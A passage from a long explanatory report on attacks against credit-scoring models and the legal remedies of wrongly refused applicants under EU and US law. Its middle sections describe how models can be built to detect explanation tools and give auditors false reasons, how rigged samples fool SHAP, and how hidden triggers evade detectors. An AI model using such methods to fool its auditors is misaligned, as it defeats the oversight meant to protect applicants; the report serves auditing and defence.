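| Reopen the decisions | Partly, for mortgages in progress; no known general review of refusals |

Even the early steps are harder after an attack than they were for Equifax, which knew which change had caused the problem and on what day. An intruder may have deleted the logs that would show this, and last month's backup may contain the tampering too. The lender then has to go back to the last version it can verify and rescore everyone scored since then, including many people who turn out to be unaffected.

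When rescoring Ana's application, the lender should also use her file as it stood on the day she applied, and calculate her features as of that day. Her file today may include a loan she took out at a worse rate because of the original refusal.

False data can remain after the code that produced it is fixed. Another Equifax error from the same month put duplicates of disputed debts into 46,400 credit files. According to the CFPB, Equifax corrected the code on 12 April 2022 but took until at least November to finish removing the duplicates. A lender that saved wrong features similarly has to correct or remove them before it next refits its model.

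The mortgage companies did the most visible work to review lending decisions. Freddie Mac, Fannie Mae's counterpart, told lenders to update and resubmit applications still in process, HousingWire reported. By 2 June, lenders had received updates on corrected scores for affected loans, according to Freddie Mac (2022).

For loans already underwritten, Fannie Mae's *Equifax Coding Issue* (2022) asked much less of lenders. They did not have to reassess their decisions because of the error alone, and a loan could stand even if the corrected score was below the minimum. Fannie Mae used the corrected scores to recalculate the fees it charges lenders, but the letter doesn't tell lenders to pass any savings on to borrowers. It also doesn't mention people whom lenders had refused, which is natural because Fannie Mae buys loans and a refused application doesn't produce one.

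So the refused applicants depended on their lenders, who had the corrected scores and knew their own rules. A lender could have applied its rules to the corrected scores and sent an offer to everyone who now passed. It could also have refunded people who had paid too much. Some lenders may have done this without announcing it. A refused applicant needs the offer quickly, because months later someone else may have bought the house she wanted.

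## Models that give auditors and applicants false explanations

A refused applicant rarely sees the model, but the law often requires the lender's letter to give reasons. A regulator may rely on similar reasons to judge whether the model is fair. The lender can read the reasons from the weights of a short formula like the one that scored Ana, but needs a separate program to work them out if the model is a neural network or combines hundreds of decision trees. An attacker can build a model that makes this program give false reasons.

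### How LIME and SHAP find a reason

Research on credit scoring mostly covers two such programs, LIME and SHAP, according to *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025). Both can work without access to the model's internals. They alter an applicant's features, measure how the model's output changes, and attribute the output to the features that affect it.

LIME makes thousands of copies of an application and adds random noise to every feature in each copy. It runs the model on all the copies and fits a straight-line formula to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. It then reports the feature with the largest effect in that formula as the main reason for the decision.

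SHAP compares the applicant with a set of reference applicants, called the background data. It swaps some of her features for theirs, in many combinations, and averages the effect of each feature. These average effects add up to the difference between her result and the average result for the reference applicants.

Suppose Carla uses 50% of her credit limit and has missed one payment. The two-feature model gives her a default probability of 18.2%, so the lender refuses her. Compared with Ana, who uses 30% and has missed nothing, Carla's credit use adds 0.4 to her log-odds and the missed payment adds 0.5, so the missed payment is the main reason for the refusal. Compared with someone who uses 10%, her credit use adds 0.8 and becomes the main reason.

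Both answers are arithmetically correct. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) warns that effects can add up exactly even if the lender chose unsuitable reference applicants. So even without an attacker, the reason in the letter depends partly on this choice, which the applicant never sees.

### Hiding discrimination from the test

Many of the altered applicants look unlike any real person. Random noise can give someone 1.4 missed payments, and swapping features can produce a 20-year-old with a 25-year-old credit card. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, gave the first clear demonstration of how to exploit this. They trained a random forest to tell real applications from altered ones and used it as a switch:

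if the application looks real, use the discriminatory model; otherwise, use the harmless model

One test used the 1,000 German loan applications that also appear in several poisoning experiments. The discriminatory model approved every man and refused every woman, while the harmless model used only the loan rate as a percentage of income. Without the switch to the harmless model, LIME and SHAP both identified gender as the deciding feature.

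With the switch, LIME ranked the loan rate as the most important factor for 91% of the applications held back for testing, although gender had decided every one. A version built for SHAP moved gender out of first place in 85% of cases, but it reproduced the discriminatory model's decisions less reliably. It decided differently for 20% of the real applicants, presumably because the forest misclassified them as tests.

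The attacker has to know roughly which tool the auditor will use. Models built to deceive LIME didn't deceive SHAP, and those built to deceive SHAP had mixed success against LIME. In *SHLIME*, Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on criminal records and got nearly identical results. They then multiplied each feature's LIME score by its SHAP score. The combination was harder to deceive, but they tested it only against attacks designed for LIME or SHAP alone.

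The discrimination in the German experiment was crude, and anyone who counted approvals by gender would have found it quickly. A realistic attacker would refuse fewer people, or use postcode or occupation instead of gender. The experiment still shows that an explanation with no sign of discrimination is very weak evidence that a model is fair.

### Who could do this

Slack and colleagues had in mind a dishonest company that wants to get a biased model past customers and regulators. A contractor or an intruder could use the same method against an honest lender, which would then pass on the false reasons in good faith.

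| Who | What they alter | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest lender | Model or background data | Nothing more than it already has |
| Contractor | Model | Sample of real applications; likely explanation tool |
| Intruder | Running model | The same, plus the ability to replace the model file |
| Whoever produces the explanations | Explanation | No control over the model or its training data |

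*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) focuses on the last of these. Explanation methods often disagree, so a provider can pick whichever method or setting gives the most convenient reason.

Someone who handles only the reported scores can also distort explanations by swapping scores between people. In *The Unseen Hand* (Khan and Khan, 2026), this reduced the apparent importance of gender to almost zero on a set of diabetes records. But on the German credit data, several versions of the attack widened the gap between men and women.

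### What the refused applicant does next

Suppose an intruder makes the lender's model refuse everyone on Ana's street and hides this rule behind a harmless model based on loan payments. The lender tells Ana by letter that her payments would be too high for her income. She reapplies for 7,000 dollars instead of 10,000, which cuts the payments from 20% to 14% of her income, and the lender refuses her again.

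As with the false reasons that poisoning produces, she has nothing to dispute. She may put off the purchase for a year, or borrow elsewhere at a higher rate. Her second application also adds an enquiry to her credit file, which other lenders' models may count against her. If she complains, the lender will probably run the same explanation tool and get the same answer.

Some lenders may prefer to tell applicants what would have to change for them to be approved. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation, and *Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated* (2021) reports that it can also be manipulated.

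### Choosing the comparison instead of changing the model

Carla's example suggests an easier trick. Whoever picks the reference applicants can influence the reason, and the model stays as it was.

*Fool SHAP with Stealthily Biased Sampling* (Laberge, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2022) shows how a company could give an auditor a false explanation. The auditor finds that a model treats two groups differently and uses SHAP to estimate how much of the gap comes from group membership itself. For privacy reasons, the company supplies only a sample of 200 people from each group. It draws one sample honestly, but in the other it favours real people who make group membership look unimportant, while keeping the model's outputs for the sample close to those for the whole group.

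In 46 attacks on four datasets, rigging the sample typically cut the apparent importance of the protected feature by about 90% on two datasets and by about half on the other two. The auditor had the model's outputs for everyone and ran two statistical tests to check whether the sample was rigged, but consistently failed to detect the fraud. The attack hides the importance of only one feature at a time, and none of the data concerned loans, though one dataset came from a Portuguese bank's marketing campaign.

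Auditors can address this by drawing the sample themselves. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) recommends the same for audits of approval rates, because a company that picks the sample can make an unfair model look fair. It also recommends large samples, which leave the company less room to make changes that the auditor can't detect.

### More realistic tests

The switch wouldn't work if the altered applicants looked real. In *Improving LIME Robustness with Smarter Locality Sampling*, Saito, Capel and colleagues (2020) trained a neural network to generate more realistic applicants for LIME and caught disguised models more often on three datasets.

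Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja (2021), in *Better sampling in explanation methods can prevent dieselgate-like deception*, set a harder test by giving the attacker the same generators as the auditor. Two of their three generators made LIME much harder to deceive on the German credit data, and the third made it easier. None of them helped much on a set of crime statistics, probably because many of its features are percentages that must add up to 100, and the generators didn't enforce this.

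An older tool called IME did best, even without a generator. It calculates the same kind of values as SHAP, but by sampling directly instead of fitting a formula. An auditor doesn't need every explanation to reveal the bias, since a few that name gender are enough to start an investigation. But good generators have to learn from the training data, and Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja want the law to give inspectors access to it.

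### Detecting the switch

An auditor can also test whether a model switches its behavior for altered applicants. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, compare the model's decision on each altered applicant with its decisions on the most similar real ones. If the model switches, these decisions will often differ. On the German data, their suspicion score was −0.05 for the undisguised model and 0.12 for the disguised one with SHAP, and 0.07 and 0.18 with LIME.

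The auditor has to set the threshold before knowing whether the model is disguised. Across three datasets, any threshold between 0 and 0.12 separated disguised from undisguised models under SHAP. Under LIME, only thresholds between 0.11 and 0.12 did, and that range is too narrow to rely on with an unfamiliar model. Carmichael and Scheirer also discarded suspicious test applicants and generated new ones, which largely restored the explanations that the tools gave without an attack.

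Kumar and Kasyap (2026) describe a newer attack, with no switch to find, in *Crushing the Evidence*. They planted a trigger in neural networks and penalised the networks during training for visible sensitivity to it. On four datasets, including the German one, the trigger worked more than 90% of the time, explanation tools gave it almost no importance, and Carmichael and Scheirer's detector missed it. The auditor in this test could see all the weights.

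The standard versions of LIME and SHAP can still be fooled, LIME more easily than SHAP. Tools that use a neural network's internal gradients are vulnerable to Kumar and Kasyap's attack. IME has resisted attacks best, but Vreš and Robnik-Šikonja tested it only against models with a switch.

### Models simple enough to read

A lender with a scorecard of 50 numbers doesn't need LIME or SHAP to explain its decisions. It can see how many points an applicant lost on each feature and put the largest losses in the letter. A switch would need extra code, which would be easy to notice in such a short program.

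A short model also makes it harder to change one person's decision without affecting anyone else's. *Adversarial Multiplicity* (Chou, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) describes editing the numbers inside models built from decision trees so that one chosen person's decision flipped and everyone else's prediction stayed the same. On four datasets, two of them about credit, this worked for every person in the validation data except one, and the edited models' average squared error stayed within 1% of the best model's. The method needs roughly as many adjustable numbers as there are different people in the data. With 50 numbers and thousands of applicants, a change aimed at Ana would nearly always move other people's scores too.

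Even a model that anyone can read may be hand-picked, because a company can train many respectable models and keep the one that gives the result it wants. Chou and colleagues worked out what an auditor would need in order to catch each practice:

| What the auditor gets | Edited model | Hand-picked model |
|---|---|---|
| Documents and outputs | Missed | Missed |
| Also the ability to submit test cases | Missed | Missed |
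| Also the training data and code | Caught | Missed |
| Also a plan registered before training | Caught | Caught |

The table is based on the assumption that companies avoid outright lies because they fear penalties. That may be reasonable for a large bank, but an intruder doesn't have that fear. The auditor should therefore also check that the model described in the documents is the one used to make the decisions.

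### Auditing real decisions

*Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026) explains a model using only decisions it has already made, so there are no test applicants for the model to treat differently. The method measures how much each fact about an applicant helps to predict the decision. It fits one formula to all the decisions, hiding random sets of facts during the fitting so that the formula still gives a sensible estimate when only a few facts are available.

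They repeated Slack and colleagues' attack in ten experiments, including the German one. In nine of them, LIME and SHAP ranked the protected feature first in no more than 5% of explanations. The new method ranked it first in more than 89% of explanations every time, and in 100% in six experiments. The method also suits regulators that can see a lender's past decisions but have no right to submit new cases.

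The method finds features that predict decisions, which may not be the ones that cause them. If a model refuses people from one postcode and most of them work at the same factory, working there will also look important. The results are good enough for an auditor deciding what to investigate, but risky as advice to an applicant about what to change.

Auditors can also compare pairs of applications. They take a real application from a refused woman, change only the gender and any fields that depend on it, and submit it again. The altered application looks like an ordinary man's, so a switch would have trouble detecting it. If the model approves this version, the auditor has found the real reason for the refusal, even if the explanation tool gives a different one.

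These audits are unlikely to find a rule aimed at one person, because a single odd refusal is hard to notice among thousands of ordinary ones. If Ana complains, the lender can score her file with a simple model its own staff trained on past loans. If she clearly qualifies under that model, someone should decide her application by hand and find out why the two models gave different results.

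## What European Union law requires, and what it gives a refused applicant

Suppose Ana applies for credit at a bank in the European Union, and an attacker has added false loan records to the bank's training data. As in the earlier example, the poisoned model estimates her probability of default at 10.9% instead of 8.3%, and the bank refuses her although her credit file is correct.

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of 2024 explicitly covers this kind of attack, but the duties that matter most here don't start until 2 December 2027. Until then, Ana depends mainly on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's 2016 law on personal data. It gives her rights, but she will struggle to use them if she never learns of the attack, and the bank may not have to tell her.

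### Why credit scoring is high-risk

Most of the AI Act's duties apply only to uses that the Act classes as high-risk. Annex III lists many of these uses, and its point 5(b) covers systems that evaluate the creditworthiness of "natural persons" (people, not companies) or establish their credit score. The Act's preamble explains that a score can decide whether someone gets money, housing, electricity or a phone contract, and that it can continue old patterns of discrimination. *AI Act*, the European Commission's overview of the law, gives credit scoring that denies people a loan as an example of a high-risk use.

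Lenders can't easily escape the high-risk class. The Act exempts some listed systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but it never exempts systems that profile people, as credit scoring systems do. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) adds that, under the Commission's draft guidelines, a system can be high-risk even if a person takes part in the decision. Having an employee sign every refusal would therefore not by itself take a bank's system out of the class.

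Point 5(b) leaves out systems that detect financial fraud. If the attacker had poisoned the bank's fraud filter instead, and the filter had flagged Ana, the bank could argue that the high-risk rules don't apply. It is also unclear whether the Act covers simple scorecards, because it covers only software that "infers" its outputs from its inputs, and lawyers can argue about whether a table of 50 numbers does that.

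### What the Act requires against poisoning

The attacks listed in Article 15(5) closely match those that researchers have tried on loan models. According to the official text in the European Commission's *Article 15*, a high-risk system must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, it must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to manipulation of the training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model. A pre-trained component might be a bought-in language model that reads payslips.

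So the attack on Ana's bank is clearly covered. But the measures only have to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", so a successful attack doesn't prove that anyone broke the law. The known ways of cleaning poisoned data are unreliable, so a bank might reasonably rely more on controlling who can write to the training data.

The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits a hacker better than a contractor who plants a backdoor in a model the lender paid for. But the list of attacks isn't limited to outsiders, so the duty probably also covers the contractor's backdoor. In practice, the contractor may be the company that has to comply with that duty.

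### How the provider and the lender divide the work

The Act gives most duties to the *provider*, who develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. The *deployer* is whoever uses the system, here the lender. A bank that builds its own model is both provider and deployer. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the law with this year's changes marked, gives these definitions.

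| Matter | Provider | Lender |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Know where the training data came from; keep them as free of errors as possible | Check that the inputs it controls are relevant and representative |
| Logs | Build the system to record events automatically | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months |
| Oversight | Design the system so that people can override or stop it | Give the job to trained people with the authority to do so |
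| Serious incident | Report it, investigate and correct the system | Tell the provider and the authority |

Six months is a short time to keep logs when a poisoning attack may go unnoticed through several refits of the model. The Act requires banks to keep the logs with the records they hold under financial law, which may set a longer period.

A lender that buys a model and then changes it substantially becomes its provider. The original provider must then hand over technical documents, disclose known failure modes and give access for testing, under changes made by the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. That would help a lender inspect a contractor's work, but a dishonest contractor is unlikely to disclose a backdoor it planted.

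### When a wrongful refusal becomes a serious incident

The European Commission's *Article 73* requires the provider to report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of learning of it. The provider must not alter the system in a way that could hide the cause before it has informed the authorities. A bank that finds false loans should therefore save a copy of the poisoned model and its data before refitting it.

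It is doubtful whether Ana's refusal would count. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives an example of indirect harm in which a scoring system wrongly flags someone as unreliable and a lender then denies the loan. But a bank already has to report major computer incidents under financial law, so under the AI Act it would report only infringements of fundamental rights. The draft limits these to significant interference on a large scale, such as a scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods.

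Poisoning aimed at Ana's street might meet that test if enough people lived there. Poisoning that causes refusals for everyone using 27% to 40% of their available credit hurts far more people, but they don't share a name, a district or an ethnic background. The bank would have to decide whether large-scale failures of data protection, a fundamental right in the EU, are enough to meet the test. The Commission doesn't address this in the draft.

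The draft gives lenders 24 hours to tell the provider, and if the provider doesn't answer within another 24, the lender takes over the provider's duties. None of these reports goes to the applicant. The Commission was supposed to issue the guidance by August 2025, but the final version had not appeared when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* was written in summer 2026.

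### New dates and old models

The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force six days earlier, moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The delay applies to the classification rules, the technical requirements such as those in Article 15, and the duties of providers and lenders.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to a system put into service before 2 December 2027 only if its design changes significantly from that date on. A bank that launches a model on 1 December 2027 can therefore keep using it without meeting the new duties, whereas a bank that launches the same model a day later must comply at once. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders' older systems have no final deadline.

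Lenders refit their models regularly, so whether an old model stays exempt depends on whether refitting is a significant change. The Act's original preamble equates a significant change with a "substantial modification", a change that the provider's first conformity assessment (the formal check that a system meets the rules) did not foresee. An old model never had such an assessment, so the definition fits badly. The preamble to the Omnibus refers to changes in design, which suggests that fitting the same formula to newer loans wouldn't count, while replacing the formula with a neural network would. If so, a bank could refit an exempt model for years, and each refit would give an attacker another opportunity to poison the training data.

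Lenders also lack technical standards that define "appropriate" security. A provider that follows an official European standard is presumed to comply with the Act. The standards bodies were late, and no complete set appears to be available as of December 2026. Legal 500 warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards.

### Does the right to an explanation already apply?

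Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the part an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the right applies to decisions that are based on a high-risk system in Annex III and significantly affect someone in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

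Ana can make a decent argument that she already has the right in Article 86. That article is in Chapter IX of the Act, and the Omnibus postponed only three sections of Chapter III. The law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains that the general start date of 2 August 2026 did not change. Parliament and the Council specified what they were delaying, and they could have included Article 86.

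The bank has two answers. First, the rules that make a system high-risk are also postponed, so no credit-scoring model is legally high-risk yet. Second, Article 111(2) sets out when "this Regulation", not just Chapter III, applies to the operators of older systems. Operators include lenders, and every model in use today counts as an older system because it went into service before December 2027.

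The second answer looks stronger, although the preamble describes the exemption mainly as a way to give providers more time. If the second answer is right, Article 86 doesn't help Ana now and won't later unless the bank redesigns its model. The same arguments apply to incident reports under Article 73, which is in the same chapter. No court appears to have ruled on either question.

The dispute may matter less than it seems, because Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 will have limited practical effect beside the similar right in the GDPR. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from BEUC, the European consumer organisation that campaigned for Article 86, calls for explanations good enough for people to challenge a decision. Ana would need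 more, because even a good explanation of a poisoned model may not reveal the poisoning.

### What the GDPR requires now

The GDPR applies to both scorecards and neural networks, whether old or new. Article 5 requires a lender to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase wrong data. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ongoing integrity and resilience of the systems that process the data, and regular tests of whether the security measures work.

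Ana's default probability is personal data, because it is information about her. It is harder to say whether 10.9% is "inaccurate". Equifax argued in its American lawsuit that a score is a professional judgment, and a European bank could make the same argument. That defence is weak here, because the bank's own method would have given 8.3% on data that had not been tampered with. Under the GDPR's preamble, companies that profile people should also use appropriate statistical procedures and minimise the risk of errors.

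These GDPR rules don't appear to have changed in 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI leaves the GDPR in place, except that a new Article 4a in the AI Act lets companies process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. That could help a lender find poisoning aimed at one group, but the article doesn't oblige most lenders to look for it. A separate Commission proposal from November 2025 would loosen the GDPR's rules on reporting data breaches and automated decisions, but it doesn't appear to have become law.

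### Is a poisoned model a personal data breach?

A company normally has 72 hours to notify the data protection authority of a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people whose data are involved. The GDPR defines a breach as a failure of security that leads to the accidental or unlawful destruction, loss, alteration, disclosure of, or access to, personal data. So a hacker who alters personal data causes a breach even without stealing or reading any. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, calls unauthorised alteration an "integrity breach" in its *Guidelines 9/2022*.

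If an attacker adds a false missed payment to Ana's file, that is clearly a breach, and the lender or bureau would probably have to tell her. Poisoning is harder to classify, and whether it counts as a breach depends on how the attacker did it.

| What the attacker does | Whose data change? | Is it a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Breaks in and marks real borrowers' repaid loans as defaults | Those borrowers' | Yes, but not of Ana's data |
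| Breaks in and adds loans to invented people | No real person's | Doubtful, unless the intruder also saw real records |
| Takes out real loans and defaults on them | Nobody's; the records are true | No |
| Poisons a model that then overwrites existing customers' scores | The customers' | Probably |

In the first row, the borrowers whose records the attacker changed may lose nothing, because the false labels might exist only in a training file. Ana lost her loan even though nobody altered a record about her. The bank has to consider the risk to people in general when it decides whether to notify, so it should take her loss into account. But the duty to inform individuals most naturally means telling those whose data the attacker altered.

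Ana could argue that the attack altered her score. The score is her data, and it would have been 8.3% without the attack. The bank would reply that nobody can alter a number that didn't exist yet, and that its software calculated 10.9% from the start. The bank probably has the better argument on the ordinary meaning of "alteration". Ana's case would be stronger if she were already a customer and the poisoned model had replaced a stored score of 8.3%.

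Some models, such as nearest neighbours, store their training records, so changing those records changes both the model and personal data. A formula with three weights contains no personal data, so changing its weights directly would be a breach only if it led to someone's data being altered.

This question determines who has to be told. It doesn't determine whether the bank breached its duties of accuracy and security, and a breach of those duties is enough to support a claim for compensation.

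### The score as a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The exceptions are decisions that a contract requires, that the law authorises, or that the person has explicitly agreed to. When a company relies on the contract or consent exception, it must let the person give their view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

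Credit bureaus used to be able to avoid this by saying that they only calculated scores, while lenders could say that their own staff made the decisions. In *SCHUFA Holding* (C-634/21), after a bank refused her a loan, a German woman asked the bureau SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in December 2023 that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led to refusal in almost every case. The judges worried that a narrower reading would leave a gap in protection, because the lender usually can't explain a bureau's score and the bureau would have no duty to.

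If a bureau's poisoned model had scored Ana, she could therefore bring her claim about the automated decision against the bureau as well as the bank. If the bank's own model refused her automatically, Article 22 applies to the bank directly. Her position is weaker if an employee really weighed the score against other evidence, but not much weaker if the employee approved every output without looking.

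### What the explanation has to contain

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract at 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment, and she asked how the credit bureau had reached its result. In February 2025 the Court held that the bureau must explain, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data.

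The Court said it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is sufficient. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the disputed information to the authority or court, which then weighs both sides' interests.

The bank could truthfully tell Ana that it would have approved her if she had used less than about 27% of her credit limit, because this is true of the poisoned model. She has no way to know that the unpoisoned model would have accepted her. Attackers can also build models that produce false explanations.

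A human review is more useful, provided the reviewer has real authority. Running the model again will only produce 10.9% again, but a reviewer who sees 30% credit use and no missed payments may wonder why the bank refused.

Ana may have had a better route to such a review for the past two weeks. The Consumer Credit Directive of 2023 requires EU countries to apply new rules from 20 November 2026 to most consumer loans of up to 100,000 euros, though not mortgages. If a lender's assessment involves automated processing, the consumer can ask for an explanation, give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The rules don't require the process to be *solely* automated, so the bank can't avoid them by showing that an employee was involved. In practice, Ana's rights depend on whether her country has put the directive into national law.

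### Compensation after an attack

Article 82 of the GDPR lets people claim compensation for financial and other harm caused by an infringement. Ana has to prove the infringement, her loss and the link between them. If she borrowed elsewhere at a higher rate, her loss includes the extra interest.

The leading ruling on hacks concerns Bulgaria's national tax agency. In July 2019 intruders broke into its systems, and the personal data of more than six million people ended up on the internet. One of them sued for about 510 euros because she feared that someone would misuse her data. In *Natsionalna agentsia za prihodite* (C-340/21), decided in December 2023, the Court held that a successful attack doesn't by itself prove that security was inadequate. But the agency, not the victim, has to prove that its measures were appropriate, and it can't escape liability merely because criminals caused the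 damage. The Court also held that fear of future misuse can itself count as harm.

That case was about disclosure, but its reasoning on security seems to apply to altered data and models too. That would help Ana a great deal, because she could never show from outside the bank how it guards its training data.

The applicant would still have to show that the poisoning caused her refusal. The bank can check this in seconds by scoring her file with a clean version of the model. Her right to see her own data doesn't clearly cover that test, the training data or the incident report, so she would need a court or a data protection authority to order the bank to produce them. She must also suspect an attack before she can do any of this. No court appears to have awarded compensation for a loan refused because of a poisoned model.

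### What banks owe their supervisors

The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), in force for financial firms since January 2025, fits the attack itself better. Under DORA, a computer incident is an unplanned event that compromises the security of a firm's systems and harms its data or services. The data don't have to be about a real person, so false loans to invented borrowers qualify when an intruder adds them, even if they aren't a personal data breach.

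DORA also requires banks to protect the integrity of their data, keep backups, test their systems and control outside suppliers through their contracts. A bank must notify its supervisor of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it, then send more detailed reports. A slow poisoning attack may not meet the thresholds for a major incident, which depend on factors such as the number of clients affected and how long the disruption lasts.

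After a major incident that affects clients' financial interests, the bank must also tell its clients. It is unclear whether a refused applicant counts as a client. DORA itself gives individuals no right to compensation. Its list of financial firms also leaves out credit bureaus, as well as lenders that offer only consumer loans and have no banking licence. A bureau that supplies a bank may still have to meet similar requirements under its contract.

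### Why the new product liability rules don't cover a lost loan

The new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so people can claim against a manufacturer without proving negligence. Weak cybersecurity can make a product defective, and a hacker's involvement doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability.

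But the directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination don't by themselves lead to liability. Ana's extra interest is pure economic loss, so she can't claim it under the directive. The Commission also proposed a directive to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Some national laws may give her another claim, though courts in many countries are reluctant to award damages for purely financial harm.

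### Ana's position before and after December 2027

| | December 2026 | After 2 December 2027, new or redesigned model | After 2 December 2027, old model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to guard against poisoning | General security duties in the GDPR and, for banks, DORA | Also Article 15(5), which names poisoning | As in 2026 |
| Explanation | GDPR for automated decisions; consumer credit rules for many loans | Also Article 86 where those don't apply | Article 86 probably doesn't apply |
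| Notice of the attack to Ana | Only if it is a data breach with a high risk to people, and probably only if her own data changed | No new right | No new right |
| Compensation | GDPR, if she proves her loss and its cause | Same; the AI Act adds no claim of its own | Same |

Ana's main gain after 2027 would be indirect. A provider that documents its data sources, keeps logs and has specific defences against poisoning is more likely to prevent the attack, or at least to detect it. If she sued, those records could also help her prove what went wrong.

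### Was the postponement justified?

In the preamble to the Omnibus, EU lawmakers justified the delay mainly by pointing to late standards and missing national authorities, and said that keeping the original date risked a significant rise in costs. The authorities were indeed missing. Almost a year after the deadline, the Future of Privacy Forum could name only five countries that had fully notified the Commission of their national contact points. Without standards, lenders might have spent heavily on measures that the authorities later judged wrong, and Article 15(5) is especially hard to interpret without technical guidance.

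The GDPR and DORA already bind most of the lenders involved, which also supports the case for delay. A bank that leaves its training data open to anyone is breaking the law today.

But those laws don't require a lender to look for poisoned data or hidden flaws in a model it has bought, and general security teams may not think to check for either. The delay leaves applicants without that specific protection for sixteen months. When the Commission proposed the delay, Euronews (2025) listed assessing loan applications, analysing CVs and marking school exams among the uses affected.

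Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the AI Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the Omnibus postponed this problem without fixing it. If she is right, lenders will face the same excessive duties in December 2027. That would be a reason to change the duties, but it wouldn't show that applicants need less protection from an attack.

The exemption for old models is harder to defend than the new date. It rewards lenders that launch a model shortly before the deadline and discourages them from improving one afterwards. A bank that replaces a vulnerable model with a safer design takes on all the new duties, which it would avoid by keeping the vulnerable one. Lawmakers could have avoided most of this by giving private lenders a final deadline, as they did for systems used by public authorities.

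## What United States law requires, and what it gives a refused applicant

In the United States, a refused applicant has much stronger rights if an attacker altered her credit file than if the attacker altered the lender's model. For example, Ana and Dina both use 30% of their credit limit and have never missed a payment. An insider at a credit bureau adds a false missed payment to Ana's file, so her lender calculates a default probability of 13.0% and refuses her. Dina's file is correct, but an intruder has raised the weight on credit use in her lender's model from 2 to 3, so her lender calculates a default probability of 10.9% and refuses her too.

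### Disputing the false entry

Ana can rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970, which governs credit bureaus and the companies that use their reports. Her lender must tell her that it refused her partly because of a credit report, and name the bureau that supplied it. It must also tell her that she has 60 days to request a free copy of the report and that she can dispute any errors. If the lender used a credit score, it must also tell her the score and the main factors that lowered it.

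Once Ana disputes the missed payment, the bureau normally has 30 days to investigate, or 45 if she sends more information during that time. If the company that supposedly reported the missed payment can't verify it, the bureau must delete the entry, which should clear Ana's file. If a thief had borrowed in her name, she could send the bureau an identity theft report, and the bureau would have to block the false debt within four business days.

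Ana can also ask the bureau to notify any lender that received her report in the past six months. But the lender doesn't have to reconsider its refusal, and 30 days may be too long for someone buying a house.

### Why a false entry doesn't prove a breach

The Act requires bureaus to follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy". In *Cahlin v. General Motors Acceptance Corp.* (1991), a federal appeals court held that a bureau isn't liable for an inaccurate report if it shows that its procedures were reasonable. Some other courts require the applicant to show that the procedures were unreasonable.

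A bureau that let one clerk rewrite files unchecked, as TRW did, would have trouble defending itself. But if Ana's bureau required a second approver, whom the insider also bribed, and its monitoring caught them both within days, a court might well find its procedures reasonable, even though Ana lost her loan. To argue otherwise, she would need the bureau's logs and internal rules, which she could get only through a lawsuit.

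She has a simpler case if she disputes the entry and the bureau keeps it without a reasonable investigation, because by then the bureau knows about the problem.

If the bureau was merely negligent, Ana can recover only her actual losses. If it broke the law wilfully, she can claim 100 to 1,000 dollars without proving a loss, and possibly punitive damages. She must sue within two years of discovering the violation and within five years of the violation itself. Someone who first learned of the 2022 Equifax error from the settlement notice had about six months left to sue.

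### Who can sue: TransUnion v. Ramirez

Ana also has to show that the false entry harmed her. In the leading case on this, Sergio Ramirez went to a Nissan dealership in February 2011, according to TransUnion's court papers (2020). TransUnion's credit report wrongly flagged him as a possible match with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and others with whom Americans may not do business. He didn't get the car loan. TransUnion had compared only names and hadn't checked his date of birth or address, according to the National Consumer Law Center, which campaigns for consumers.

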